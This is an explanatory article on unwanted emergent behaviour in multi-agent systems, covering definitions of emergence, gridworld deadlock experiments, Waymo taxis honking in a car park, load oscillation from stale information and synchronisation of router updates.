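# Unwanted emergent behaviour in deployed multi-agent systems: degraded service, security vulnerabilities and unexpected failure

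## Agents, multi-agent systems and the service they provide

Unwanted emergent behaviour is a harmful pattern that appears when several agents interact and that nobody could find by examining each agent alone. The phantom traffic jam is a familiar example from outside computing. Cars on a busy motorway slow down, stop and move off again a minute later, with no accident, roadworks or merging lane to explain the delay. The traffic stops even though every driver keeps a reasonable distance and brakes when the car in front brakes.

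Physicists have produced such jams on purpose. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) had students drive identical small cars around a flat circular lane, 314 metres round, in the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. The students were told to drive safely, in their own manner, at a target speed of 30 kilometres per hour. Traffic flowed with 25 cars, but with 30 a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars formed and travelled backwards around the ring at about 20 kilometres per hour, roughly the speed at which jams travel on real expressways. The five extra cars had shortened the average gap between bumpers from 8.7 metres to 6.6. The experimenters put the threshold somewhere between 25 and 28 cars, and the simulation of the same ring in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) sustained jams from 27 cars upwards. Density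 was not the only factor. On the first of the two days, the drivers were extremely cautious and the swings in speed did not grow with the number of cars. The team left most of that day out of its main analysis.

A small disturbance can stop traffic. One driver gets a little too close to the car ahead and brakes lightly. The driver behind reacts a moment later, with less room left, and brakes slightly harder, and the next driver brakes harder still. The disturbance dies out within a few cars if the gaps are wide, but if they are narrow it grows until somebody stops.

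Controlling a single car can be enough to remove the jam. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a similar ring. Once a wave had formed, software (in two experiments) or a trained driver (in the third) kept one car close to the average speed of the traffic instead of rushing to close each gap. The wave died away without anyone retraining the other drivers, fuel use fell by up to 40%, and the flow of cars rose by up to 15%. The other drivers had been told to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not deliberately smooth the wave themselves. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to remove jams than about how readily jams form in ordinary driving.

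### Agents and the loop they run

Many computer systems now consist of agents, which are programs or machines that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions towards a goal. This broad definition includes self-driving cars, chess engines and programs that bid for advertising space by fixed rules. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents more narrowly, as systems that also use feedback from the world to adapt the policy by which they act. The broader definition works better for studying interaction, because programs with fixed rules can clog a shared resource as thoroughly as programs that learn.

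A language-model agent uses a large language model to plan. The model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text in response to text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes the result as a loop of planning, acting and observing.

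Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes on start-up. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model generates a plan and a first request, perhaps to open the error log. The harness opens the log and adds its contents to the text that the model receives next. Given the log, the model generates a request to edit one line, then a request to run the program again. If the program still crashes, the new error message goes into the text and the loop continues, until the model reports that the work is complete or the harness reaches a limit or a checkpoint where a person must approve the next step. ("Plan" is shorthand. Reid and colleagues use it for output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it.)

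Because the loop runs on accumulated text, anything added to that text, including text from another agent, can change the agent's next action. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, so an agent that completes a task on one attempt may fail on the next.

### How agents affect one another

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another. The agents can have the same design. Reid and colleagues count every running copy of a program as an agent with its own context, so a hundred copies of one customer-service agent make a multi-agent system if they affect each other at all.

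The most obvious channel is a message. In an insurance company, an agent that sorts incoming claims may pass one to an agent that assesses it, either as a form with fixed fields (claim number, policy number, amount) or as a paragraph of prose. The assessing agent then works from whatever it received.

Agents can also affect one another without communicating when they share a limited resource, such as processor time, network capacity or database connections, because what one agent uses is unavailable to the others. The effect is often sudden, because many services slow down gradually as load rises and then, past some point, very sharply.

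The third channel is a shared environment, where one agent changes something and another responds to the change. Retailers' pricing programs interact this way when they read competitors' current prices and adjust their own, and so do two office assistants that edit the same calendar for different employees. The channels can overlap, since a shared file can serve as a message and its storage space is a resource. Distinguishing them still matters in practice, because an engineer who inspects only the messages will miss interactions through the other two channels.

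Systems of all these kinds are in daily use. ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, has an orchestrator agent that coordinates several specialised language-model agents across an organisation's departments. Some coding agents do the same on a smaller scale, starting worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, they found that such deliberate coordination was still rare. Most organisations had several agents but had not connected them, and productivity agents interacted mainly by accident, in documents, calendars and codebases.

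Older kinds of automated software have been in use for much longer. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) lists early applications in diagnosing faults on the space shuttle and sequencing aircraft landing at Sydney airport. An everyday example is online advertising, where programs acting for advertisers and publishers bid in auctions that an exchange settles within milliseconds. Waymo's driverless taxis form a fleet in which each car senses and plans for itself but shares streets, kerbs and chargers with the others.

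Ownership differs across these examples. One organisation may run every agent, as with an internal claims system. Several organisations may send agents into a setting with agreed rules, as when pricing programs from rival retailers compete in a marketplace that Amazon governs. Agents may also interact with unknown agents on the public internet, with no common authority. A company can move from the first situation to the third without noticing. For example, if it builds a help desk for human customers and a customer sends a personal agent to ask questions, an agent of unknown design has joined the system. Each organisation can normally inspect and stop only its own agents, which limits what it can do about a problem.

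### Quality of service

People who use a multi-agent system care about the service it provides and rarely about which agent did what. ETSI's *QoS aspects for popular services in mobile networks* (2011), a European telecommunications standard, uses the International Telecommunication Union's definition of quality of service, which covers everything about a service that affects how well it meets the "stated and implied needs" of its user. An implied need counts even if nobody wrote it down. The standard also insists on an end-to-end view. Engineers can measure each section of a network separately, but the user experiences the combined effect of all of them.

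Latency is the time a service takes to answer a request, and throughput is the number of requests it handles per second. The error rate is the share of requests that fail. Availability is the fraction of time the service is usable. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives 99.95% as the published availability target for one of its cloud products, which allows a little over four hours of downtime a year. Correctness is whether the answers are right. Cost and fairness also matter once agents share resources, because language-model calls cost money and one agent can use so much that the others get too little, even when the system's totals look normal.

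Averages of these measures can mislead. The Google chapter describes a service that answers a typical request in about 50 milliseconds while 5% of requests take twenty times as long. If all the other requests took exactly 50 milliseconds, the average would be 97.5 milliseconds, which is within a target of 100, yet one request in twenty would take a full second. Engineers therefore look at percentiles. The 99th percentile of latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish. Averages over time can also hide bursts of requests, which agents produce when they happen to act at the same time. A service that receives 200 requests in every even-numbered second and none in between has the same average load as one that receives a steady 100 per second, but it needs twice the capacity at its peaks.

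### Security, faults and feedback

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, give the standard definition of security as the combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that nobody obtains information without authorisation, integrity means that nobody alters the system or its data without authorisation, and availability here means that authorised users can get the service when they need it. In the insurance example, an outsider who reads a claimant's medical records breaches confidentiality, one who changes the amount of a claim breaches integrity, and one who floods the system with fake claims until real ones go unanswered breaches availability. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone breach any of these three properties.

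The same paper gives "failure", "error" and "fault" the distinct meanings that engineers usually use, though everyday speech treats the words as synonyms. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

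A pricing program might misread the comma in "1,000" and store the price as 1. The defective line of code is a fault, which stays dormant until somebody lists an item at that price. The wrong number in memory is an error. If a later check detects and discards the number, no failure occurs. If the program offers the item to customers for 1, it has failed. If a competitor's pricing program then reads the offer and cuts its own price to match, the first program's failure is an external fault for the second.

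A system may fail only partially, losing some functions or speed but continuing in what engineers call a degraded mode. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when software follows its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

The phantom jam does not fit this vocabulary well. The failure is clear, since cars that should be moving have stopped, but the fault is harder to locate. An investigator could name the drivers' habit of closing gaps, or the decision to put 30 cars on a 314-metre ring, but inspecting any single car would reveal neither. The cause is how the drivers' responses connect, which can be described as a feedback loop.

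In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input and strengthens or weakens the original change. A thermostat weakens a rise in temperature by turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the loop strengthens the sound, and the howl gets louder with each pass through the amplifier. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control engineering textbook, notes that feedback can make a system robust to uncertainty but can also make it unstable if badly applied. Delay is a common cause of instability. If the radiators stay hot long after the thermostat has switched them off, the room gets too hot, then too cold, and the temperature keeps swinging even though the thermostat is working as designed.

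Each driver on the ring runs a small correcting loop of this sort, braking when the gap closes and accelerating when it opens, with a delay for reaction time. Each loop keeps its driver from hitting the car in front. But when the cars are dense enough, the chain of loops amplifies a tap on the brake into a standstill, which eventually travels around the ring to the driver who first braked.

Linked software agents can do three kinds of harm. They can degrade service, so that users wait longer, pay more or get wrong answers. They can create a security vulnerability, where agents that are safe on their own combine to let an outsider read, change or block something. They can also cause unexpected failures, through combinations of actions that no designer considered. A single incident may involve more than one kind of harm. For example, an overload that locks customers out degrades the service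 and takes away its availability, and it may well surprise the people who built it.

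## What makes emergent behaviour unwanted, and what does not count

Philosophers use "emergence" for two ideas. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a pattern strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the facts about it from the facts about the parts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear example. A weakly emergent pattern is merely unexpected, given the rules that the parts follow.

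Engineers need the concept of weak emergence. Software agents are programs, so anyone with the code, the starting state and a full record of the inputs could in principle rerun the system and reproduce the failure. No log or simulation would be enough to explain a strongly emergent outage. Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for strong emergence outside consciousness.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and gives a more exact account of weak emergence. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and from the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters from outside and, in a system that involves chance, each chance event. The definition can therefore accommodate the randomness in a language model's output.

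Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions for a long time. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run it. (It does not: Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, report that it settles down after 1,103 steps.)

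Counting behaviour as emergent only if it can be found "only by simulation" is too strict for engineering purposes. Some harmful interactions are easy to work out by hand once somebody thinks of them, and they do just as much damage. The useful condition is that nobody could find the pattern by examining each agent alone. A pattern that meets this condition counts whether finding it takes a simulation, an equation or a minute's thought about two agents together.

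### Two formal definitions

In 2003 the researcher Kubik proposed to define emergence by subtraction: take what the whole system does and remove what the agents would do without interacting. Szabo and Teo write this as

$$L_\xi = L_{whole} - L_{sum}$$

Each $L$ is a set of system states, where a state describes the environment and every agent at one moment. To get $L_{whole}$, one starts the system, lets the agents interact and records every distinct state until one repeats. To get $L_{sum}$, one runs each agent alone in the same environment and combines the separate records in every possible way. The minus sign removes from $L_{whole}$ any state that is also in $L_{sum}$, leaving $L_\xi$, the states that the system reaches only because its agents interact.

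Szabo and Teo combine the records with a rule they call superimposition, written ⊕. It lays one agent's record over another's, position by position. A symbol for an agent replaces a symbol for bare ground, and any symbol replaces a blank. Where two agents occupy the same position, the one on top stays. The result therefore depends on the order in which the records are laid down, so the calculation has to go through every order.

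The phantom traffic jam fits this definition well. Suppose a state records each car's position and speed, and every car starts at 30 kilometres per hour. Nothing makes a car stop when it is alone on the ring, so no combination of solo drives contains a stopped car. Cars do stop on the crowded ring, so the jam is in $L_\xi$.

Szabo and Teo tried the method on simulated ducks and geese that avoid collisions, match the speed of nearby birds of their own type and stay close to them. In one run with ten birds, the system passed through 12 distinct states before it began to repeat. All but the starting state were in $L_\xi$, and ten of those 11 showed a flock, meaning at least five birds of one type flying together. The other came one step into the run, before any flock had formed. Kubik would have called all 11 states emergent. Szabo and Teo treat them as a starting point for identifying emergent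 properties, because a property such as flocking can take several states to appear.

This method requires a lot of computation. Over repeated runs with ten birds on an eight-by-eight grid, $L_{whole}$ held 26 states on average and $L_{sum}$ held 13,314,066, most of which could never occur in practice. The calculation took about an hour. Szabo and Teo later skipped $L_{sum}$ and instead estimated how strongly the agents interact.

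$L_\xi$ also does not separate harmful behaviour from beneficial behaviour, which is a worse problem for engineers. Szabo and Teo leave that sorting to a later step. When agents exist to work together, $L_\xi$ includes nearly everything they do. For example, an insurance company's assessing agent never receives a claim when run alone, so every claim it settles correctly would count as emergent.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare verdicts instead of states. They call a property emergent when

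$$\mathcal{F}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \neq \bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{F}(\pi_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent $i$, the rule it uses to choose actions. The bold $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the joint policy of all $N$ agents acting together. $\mathcal{F}$ is a specification, which is true if all the behaviour conforms to it and false otherwise. The large ⋀ joins the results for agents 1 to $N$ with "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent conforms to the specification on its own.

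Emergent behaviour is unwanted when every agent passes alone but the whole system fails, and welcome when some agent fails alone but the whole passes, as when a checking agent catches a careless agent's mistakes. If both sides of the formula are false, it registers no emergence, even though the interaction may have added a second harm to the one caused by an agent's own fault. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to one requirement at a time.

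Some requirements, however, make no sense for a single agent. *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides by Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, gives the example of a self-driving car that must avoid collisions, although "collision" has no meaning for the brakes or the steering. Altmann and colleagues allow for this by separating the intended specification of the whole system, $\mathcal{F}^*$, from the local specifications $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1$ to $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_N$ that designers give to the agents. The conjunction of the local specifications only approximates $\mathcal{F}^*$. Unwanted emergent behaviour occurs when every agent meets its own specification but the system still violates $\mathcal{F}^*$.

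Designers approximate a second time when they build or train each agent, because the agent usually meets its local specification only most of the time. Single-agent systems have this problem too, but the loss from splitting one goal among several agents occurs only in multi-agent systems.

### Five coins and a doorway

To demonstrate the gap, Altmann and colleagues built two gridworlds, which are small maps of square cells where two agents move up, down, left or right. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. Some agents planned a route over the map, and others learned by trial and error. The team prepared each agent without regard to the other and then put the two together, as might happen in a factory that buys machines from different vendors.

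In one world, the agents have to collect all the coins on a quarter circle in as few steps as possible. The left agent starts equally far from the top-left and bottom-right coins, so it picks one more or less at random. If it picks the bottom-right coin, it arrives too late because the other agent started four steps closer. It then heads for the next coin and is too late again. In the example with five coins, the left agent trails behind for the whole run and collects nothing, while the other agent takes 20 steps to collect them all. This run would still pass a test that checked only whether all the coins had been collected.

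The team gave the planners a step cost that varied slightly from row to row, which broke the tie and sent the left agent upwards. They gave the learning agents a distance measure that treated a coin as further away if the other agent was on the path to it. With either change, the left agent took the two top coins and the other agent took three. The team also tried 20 random layouts of 2 to 12 coins. Both types of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of them, and the changes saved at least four steps on average. The chase can still return if two paths cross only just before the coin, because the extra distance then takes effect too late.

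The other world has two rooms joined by a narrow door. Each agent must reach a target in the opposite room, and both start at the same distance from the door. They arrive together and block each other until the program stops the run after 30 steps. For the learning agents, the team added a cell that one of them had to visit first, which delayed it by two steps. Both agents then reached their targets, in 13 steps on average. The team gave the planning agents a distorted map of step costs, which led one of them around the middle of its room, and they needed 16.8 steps.

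The repair makes one agent worse at its own job, since it now takes a longer route than it would need alone. An engineer who scored each agent separately would reject the repair.

The two definitions also treat the deadlock differently. Each agent, run alone, passes through the cell in front of the door. If states record only positions, "one agent on each side of the door" is therefore already among the combinations in $L_{sum}$, and subtraction removes it from $L_\xi$. Subtraction then misses the failure, which is that the agents never leave those positions. Comparing verdicts detects it, because each agent meets its requirement alone and the pair fails, but only if somebody has stated the requirement for the pair.

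These are toy worlds, and the team designed the repairs after learning what had gone wrong. They illustrate the definition but don't show how often such failures occur or how easily engineers could repair them in a warehouse. Training was also unreliable, since only six of ten runs for the doorway converged.

### Faults that do not count

Many problems in multi-agent systems are not emergent. A practical check is whether the harm would still occur if the suspect agent ran alone on inputs it should be able to handle. If it would, the harm is probably not emergent.

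The insurance company could also fail in ways that are not emergent. If the assessing agent drops the last digit of every amount, it has a bug, which a test with one form would reveal. If its server loses power and claims pile up, a component has failed. If an outsider floods the company with forged claims, that is an attack, and somebody intended the harm. If managers reward the agent for closing claims quickly and it rejects them all, it has a bad goal, and would do the same damage with one claim and no other agents. Altmann and colleagues note that many of the surprises in AI come from badly defined goals, which a system follows more strictly than anyone intended.

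Now suppose the sorting agent passes every unclear claim to the assessing agent for a decision, and the assessing agent returns every unclear claim to the sorting agent for clarification. Each rule is sensible, and each agent passes its own tests. Together, the two rules produce unwanted emergent behaviour, because an unclear claim circulates between the agents until somebody notices how much it is costing.

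Real incidents mix these causes. The pricing program that misread a comma had a bug. If rival programs then match its price and keep undercutting one another, the resulting fall in prices is emergent, and fixing the bug leaves the market just as exposed to the next mistake. Similarly, an attacker can exploit a weakness in how agents connect. It is better to classify each contributing cause than to give the whole incident a single label.

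### The honking cars

A case from San Francisco is close to the boundary of what counts as unwanted. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that Waymo's driverless taxis began honking at one another in a car park there on 28 July 2024. Randol White, who lived next door, told the Los Angeles Times for *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that he had found it funny at first, but that it happened several times a day and often woke him at night.

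The taxis honked because of a safety feature that sounded a Waymo car's horn when another vehicle reversed towards it, as heise online explained in *Honking in parking lots at night*. The feature can prevent a low-speed collision on a street, but in the car park the taxis kept triggering it by reversing into spaces next to other taxis. A Waymo director later said that the company had intended the cars to honk on public roads but never in the car park, as Engadget reported in *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*.

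There is a good argument that the honking by Waymo's parked taxis was a defect in one agent. The horn rule had no exception for Waymo's own premises, and a tester could have triggered the horn in any car park with one taxi and one ordinary car. The effect of parking the taxis side by side was predictable without a simulation. heise online wrote of chain reactions, but it described the trigger as a reversing car, not another horn, so there may have been no feedback loop.

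Still, although each taxi honked as designed, a taxi alone in the car park would have stayed quiet. Sophia Tung, a resident who livestreamed the car park, noticed that the honking got worse when cars bunched up or the queue reached the street. The nightly honking counts as emergent, but only just, because it needed a fleet. It would not meet Bedau's stricter condition.

The attempt to fix the honking produced a better example. Waymo said its first fix stopped the honking in the car park but led to a jam on the street, according to Newser's *Waymos self honking wakes neighbors*. One resident filmed six taxis driving to an adjoining street, where they appeared to get stuck. Waymo then installed a second fix.

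### Unwanted by whom?

Waymo agreed with its neighbours that the honking had to stop, but it did not agree with those in Santa Monica. Residents near two charting lots on Broadway, which Waymo had used since November 2024, complained of reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights and congestion in the alley. The company cut the beeps' noise by more than 90% through software updates, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press in *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, but it defied the city's order to close the lots at night and argued in court that its operations were lawful.

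In July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. The judge found a reasonable probability that the city would win its public nuisance claim, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). In September a court suspended that order during Waymo's appeal, as Hall reported in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026). The nuisance claim still had to go to trial.

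So neighbours can object to a behaviour that the operator finds acceptable. But most of the Santa Monica complaint is not about emergence. Anyone can estimate the noise of twenty beeping cars from the noise of one, and the cars need not affect one another. The congestion in the alley is a better candidate for emergence, since cars there get in each other's way.

The dispute also shows that the definition of unwanted behaviour depends on whose requirements count. Altmann and colleagues let the system's designer or user decide what the system as a whole ought to do, which leaves out neighbours trying to sleep. If only owners and users can set requirements, a nuisance to bystanders becomes unwanted behaviour when the owner has to answer for it, because the owner needs the system to be lawful even if no specification says so. This rule is workable, but the owner can discover a requirement very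 late, as in Santa Monica, where the injunction came twenty months after the lots opened. An operator that asks the neighbours beforehand will usually learn of the requirement sooner and more cheaply.

### Is "emergent" only a name for ignorance?

Rushby suspects that emergence, as applied to system failures, is "more glitter than substance". He observes that people call a quality emergent when their theories do not explain how it arises from the parts. Once somebody adds the missing detail, the quality becomes what he calls resultant, a straightforward consequence of the parts. For example, traffic jams look emergent until a model includes the fact that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake. More sophisticated models also predict phantom jams. On this view, weak emergence only reflects gaps in current theories.

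Bedau rejects that conclusion. He holds that whether a derivation without simulation exists is a formal matter, independent of what anyone knows. A being with vastly greater powers of calculation would simulate faster than people do, but would still have to simulate. It is difficult to show that no shortcut exists for a particular system. Even for the R pentomino, Bedau says only that there is no simpler method "as far as anyone knows". *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts some philosophers' objection that his definition can only be about knowledge.

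Chalmers accepts that emergence depends on the observer and calls it a psychological property. One of his examples, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that overloads at around 35 users. The number 35 need not appear anywhere in the code. An engineer who knew how much memory and processor time each user took might calculate the limit, while a newcomer would be astonished by it.

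Rushby is right about surprise, but the condition that matters to engineers does not depend on it. The two agents at the doorway will pass every test run on one agent alone, however well their designers understand the deadlock. Understanding a harmful interaction makes it easier to prevent, but the evidence for it still appears only when the agents interact.

Rushby's objection does apply to people who use "emergent" as an explanation. An incident report that concludes "the outage was emergent" doesn't identify anything to change. A useful report would explain that two agents kept returning the same claim to each other because each treated unclear forms as the other's job. Rushby allows that in complicated enough settings it may help to treat such failures as different in kind from ordinary ones, even though he traces them all to ignorance of requirements, components or interactions.

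The label can therefore be useful in practice if it leads investigators to examine the channels between agents and measure the whole system. Tung connected the honking with crowding because her two cameras covered the entire car park. An engineer who inspected a single taxi in the workshop would have found that its horn worked as designed.

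## Degraded service from delay, synchronisation and overload

*Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) sorts the unwanted emergent behaviour of software into seven classes. In thrashing, agents compete so hard for a resource that they spend more effort switching between tasks than doing them. In unwanted synchronisation, agents that should act at unrelated times act together. In unwanted oscillation, a load keeps swinging back and forth. In deadlock, agents wait for one another and none can go on, like the two at the doorway. In livelock, they stay busy but make no progress, like the insurance agents that keep returning an unclear claim to each other. A phase change is an abrupt switch from one kind of behaviour to another after a small change in conditions, as when a few more cars on the ring produced a jam. In chaos, tiny differences at the start lead to completely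 different outcomes.

Mogul also listed suspected causes: resources that agents share without their designers realising, scale, control spread over many agents, parts that work separately but not together, misconfiguration, unexpected inputs or loads, and delays in sharing information. Rushby notes that most of Mogul's examples come from operating systems and networks and concern loss of performance and fairness.

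The classes describe symptoms, and a single incident can show several of them. An engineer also needs to know how much delay or load a particular system can take before trouble starts, and can calculate this for some mechanisms.

### Acting on old information

Suppose many agents send work to either of two servers, A and B, and each agent prefers the server that looks less busy. They read the loads from a status page that is a few seconds out of date. When A is quiet, agents move to it, and they keep moving after it has filled up because the page still shows it as quiet. Once the page shows that A is busy, the agents move to B, and again they keep moving for a few seconds too long.

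Huberman, Hogg and Kephart studied this situation in the late 1980s, and Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, later built on their equation. Let $f$ be the share of agents using server A, and let $r(f)$ be the share that would prefer A if they believed its current use to be $f$. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average $a$ times per second, using information that is $d$ seconds old. With a large number of agents,

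$$\frac{df}{dt} = a\,\bigl[\,r(f(t-d)) - f(t)\,\bigr]$$

In any short interval, agents that reconsider leave A in proportion to $f$ and arrive there in proportion to $r$. The delay affects only the arrivals, since agents choose based on what $f$ was $d$ seconds ago.

The system is in balance at the value of $f$ where $r(f) = f$. To see whether it stays there, suppose that the use of A is off balance by a small amount $x$. Let $b$ be the steepness with which preference falls as use rises, so that near the balance point $r$ drops by $b$ times any small increase in $f$. Then

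$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,x(t) - ab\,x(t-d)$$

The first term always pulls $x$ back towards zero. The second term responds to an old value of $x$, so it can go on pushing in one direction after the system has already crossed the balance point. At the threshold between swings that die out and swings that grow, $x$ oscillates steadily at some angular frequency $\omega$. Substituting $x = e^{i\omega t}$ and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

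$$\cos(\omega d) = -\frac{1}{b}, \qquad \omega = ab\,\sin(\omega d) = a\sqrt{b^2-1}$$

and so the oscillation starts at a delay of

$$d = \frac{\arccos(-1/b)}{a\sqrt{b^2-1}}$$

If $b = 3$, a rise of one percentage point in A's apparent use deters three percentage points of the agents from choosing it. If each agent also reconsiders every ten seconds on average ($a = 0.1$ per second), the threshold is about 6.8 seconds. A disturbance dies away when the status page is five seconds old, but when the page is eight seconds old, the agents begin to swing back and forth between the servers, taking roughly 25 seconds per cycle. If $b$ is 1 or less, the threshold equation has no solution, and no delay starts an oscillation.

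If the agents reconsider once a second instead of once every ten seconds, the threshold falls to about 0.68 seconds. A company that speeds up its agents without also making its status page more current can therefore push a stable system over the threshold.

More accurate agents can cause the same problem. In the model that Youssefmir and Huberman use, each agent estimates how good the two servers are, with random errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and

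$$r(f) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{G_A(f) - G_B(1-f)}{2\sigma}\right)\right]$$

$G_A$ and $G_B$ are the payoffs from using each server, and erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A smaller $\sigma$ makes $r$ steeper around the point where the servers are equally good. Agents that measure well all reach the same conclusion from the same stale page. Measurement errors spread the group across both servers because they sometimes lead agents to choose the worse one. But as the errors grow, the balance drifts away from the best division of work and towards an even split.

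The formula gives the delay at which oscillation starts but not how large the swings become. Far beyond the threshold, the swings can be chaotic. For the payoffs and errors in Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, $b$ is about 3.4 and the threshold is a little under 0.6 time units. In that example, 99% of the agents started with information 5 time units old, and the use of the two resources was chaotic at first.

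The system then settled down because the example included a remedy that Hogg and Huberman had proposed. Agents could choose among 100 strategies, which used information between 5 and 45 units old, and they moved towards those earning the most. Older information helps because agents with different delays respond to the same crowding at different times, so they no longer all move at once.

Youssefmir and Huberman replaced the smooth equation with 5,000 simulated agents and, in some simulations, found sudden bursts of instability between quiet periods. Many different mixtures of strategies keep the system stable, but agents continue to switch strategies during stable periods, so the mixture drifts at random and occasionally becomes unstable. When agents switched more often, the system recovered sooner from each burst but had more of them. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that such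 a system is safe, since its load can look the same while the mixture of strategies drifts towards instability.

### Messages that fall into step

Agents can also disrupt a service by acting at the same moment, even if nobody scheduled them to. In 1988 researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory noticed this in their network. Its routers, which pass data between parts of the network, each sent the others an update every 120 seconds. After a failure the routers came back at different points in that cycle, but within hours they were all sending their updates together. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) explains how this can happen.

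In their model, a router sends its update, processes any updates that arrive while it is busy, and only then resets its timer. Preparing an update takes 0.11 seconds, as does processing one from another router. Suppose router A's timer expires and router B's expires a moment later, while A is still working. Each router must now prepare its own update and process the other's, so both finish 0.22 seconds after A began and reset their timers at that moment. Their updates are likely to overlap again in the next round.

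Small random variations in the timers can separate the pair. But a group that survives tends to grow. A group of ten routers is busy for about 1.1 seconds in each round, compared with 0.11 seconds for a single router, so the group's cycle is longer. Each round it slips later relative to the routers outside it, until it runs into one and absorbs it, after which the larger group slips even faster.

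Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers that started at random points in a cycle of about two minutes, with timers that varied by up to a tenth of a second either way. In one run, all 20 were sending at the same time within about a day. In another run, which differed only in its random numbers, the routers were still unsynchronised at the end of the same period.

The change from mostly unsynchronised to mostly synchronised is abrupt. In Floyd and Jacobson's mathematical model, it comes at about nine routers if the timers vary by up to 0.11 seconds, and at about 22 if they vary by up to 0.3 seconds. Adding one router to a network that has always worked well can be enough to synchronise it. Floyd and Jacobson warn that the model explains the abruptness but does not predict exact numbers, and its average times were two or three times those in the simulations. The model still gives a reason to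 distrust tests on a small copy of a network, since eight routers may stay unsynchronised when twenty would synchronise.

The evidence that such updates harmed users is less direct. In May 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent runs of test messages, about one per second, from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT, and at least 3% of the messages were lost in every run. On the path to MIT the losses came every 90 seconds, because routers in New England could not forward other traffic while they processed large updates. During an audio broadcast that December, listeners lost between 50% and 85% of the data for several seconds in every 30. Periodic updates certainly caused the first problem and almost certainly the second, but Floyd and Jacobson had no direct proof in either case that the routers had synchronised.

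One possible repair is to let each router reset its timer as soon as it expires, even if the router is busy. One router's work then no longer affects another's timing. However, routers that start together, perhaps after a power cut, would stay synchronised because nothing would separate them.

Random delay prevents synchronisation and breaks it up, but it has to be large. Floyd and Jacobson found that a random component of at least ten times the processing time quickly separated the routers in a wide range of conditions. Their simplest recommendation is to draw each interval at random between half and one and a half times the intended period, so a router that should send every 120 seconds would wait between 60 and 180 seconds. This keeps the average the same and avoids extremely long or short intervals.

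Britain requires a similar remedy in electric-car chargers. Under the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply if the charger has already had an equivalent one. The regulations came into force on 30 June 2022.

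The chargers need the delay partly because the regulations also provide for default charging hours outside peak times, which they define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. These defaults move demand out of the evening peak, but they can also make thousands of chargers start together at 10 p.m. If 10,000 chargers that draw 7 kilowatts each switch on at once, demand jumps by 70 megawatts. If their starts are spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by about 0.12 megawatts per second, which gives power stations time to respond.

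The delay does not reduce the final load, which is still 70 megawatts at ten past ten. The surge is also not strictly emergent, because the chargers follow a common clock and need not affect one another. The example is still useful because it shows random delay applied to millions of ordinary decisions about when to start, with each driver's charging starting only a few minutes later at night.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

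Programs that wait for a busy server can also become synchronised. Floyd and Jacobson mention an early version of Sprite, an operating system in which each client machine checked with a file server every 30 seconds. When the server returned after a failure, many clients began their recovery procedures together, and the added load delayed the recovery considerably. In some systems this load is so great that the service never recovers by itself.

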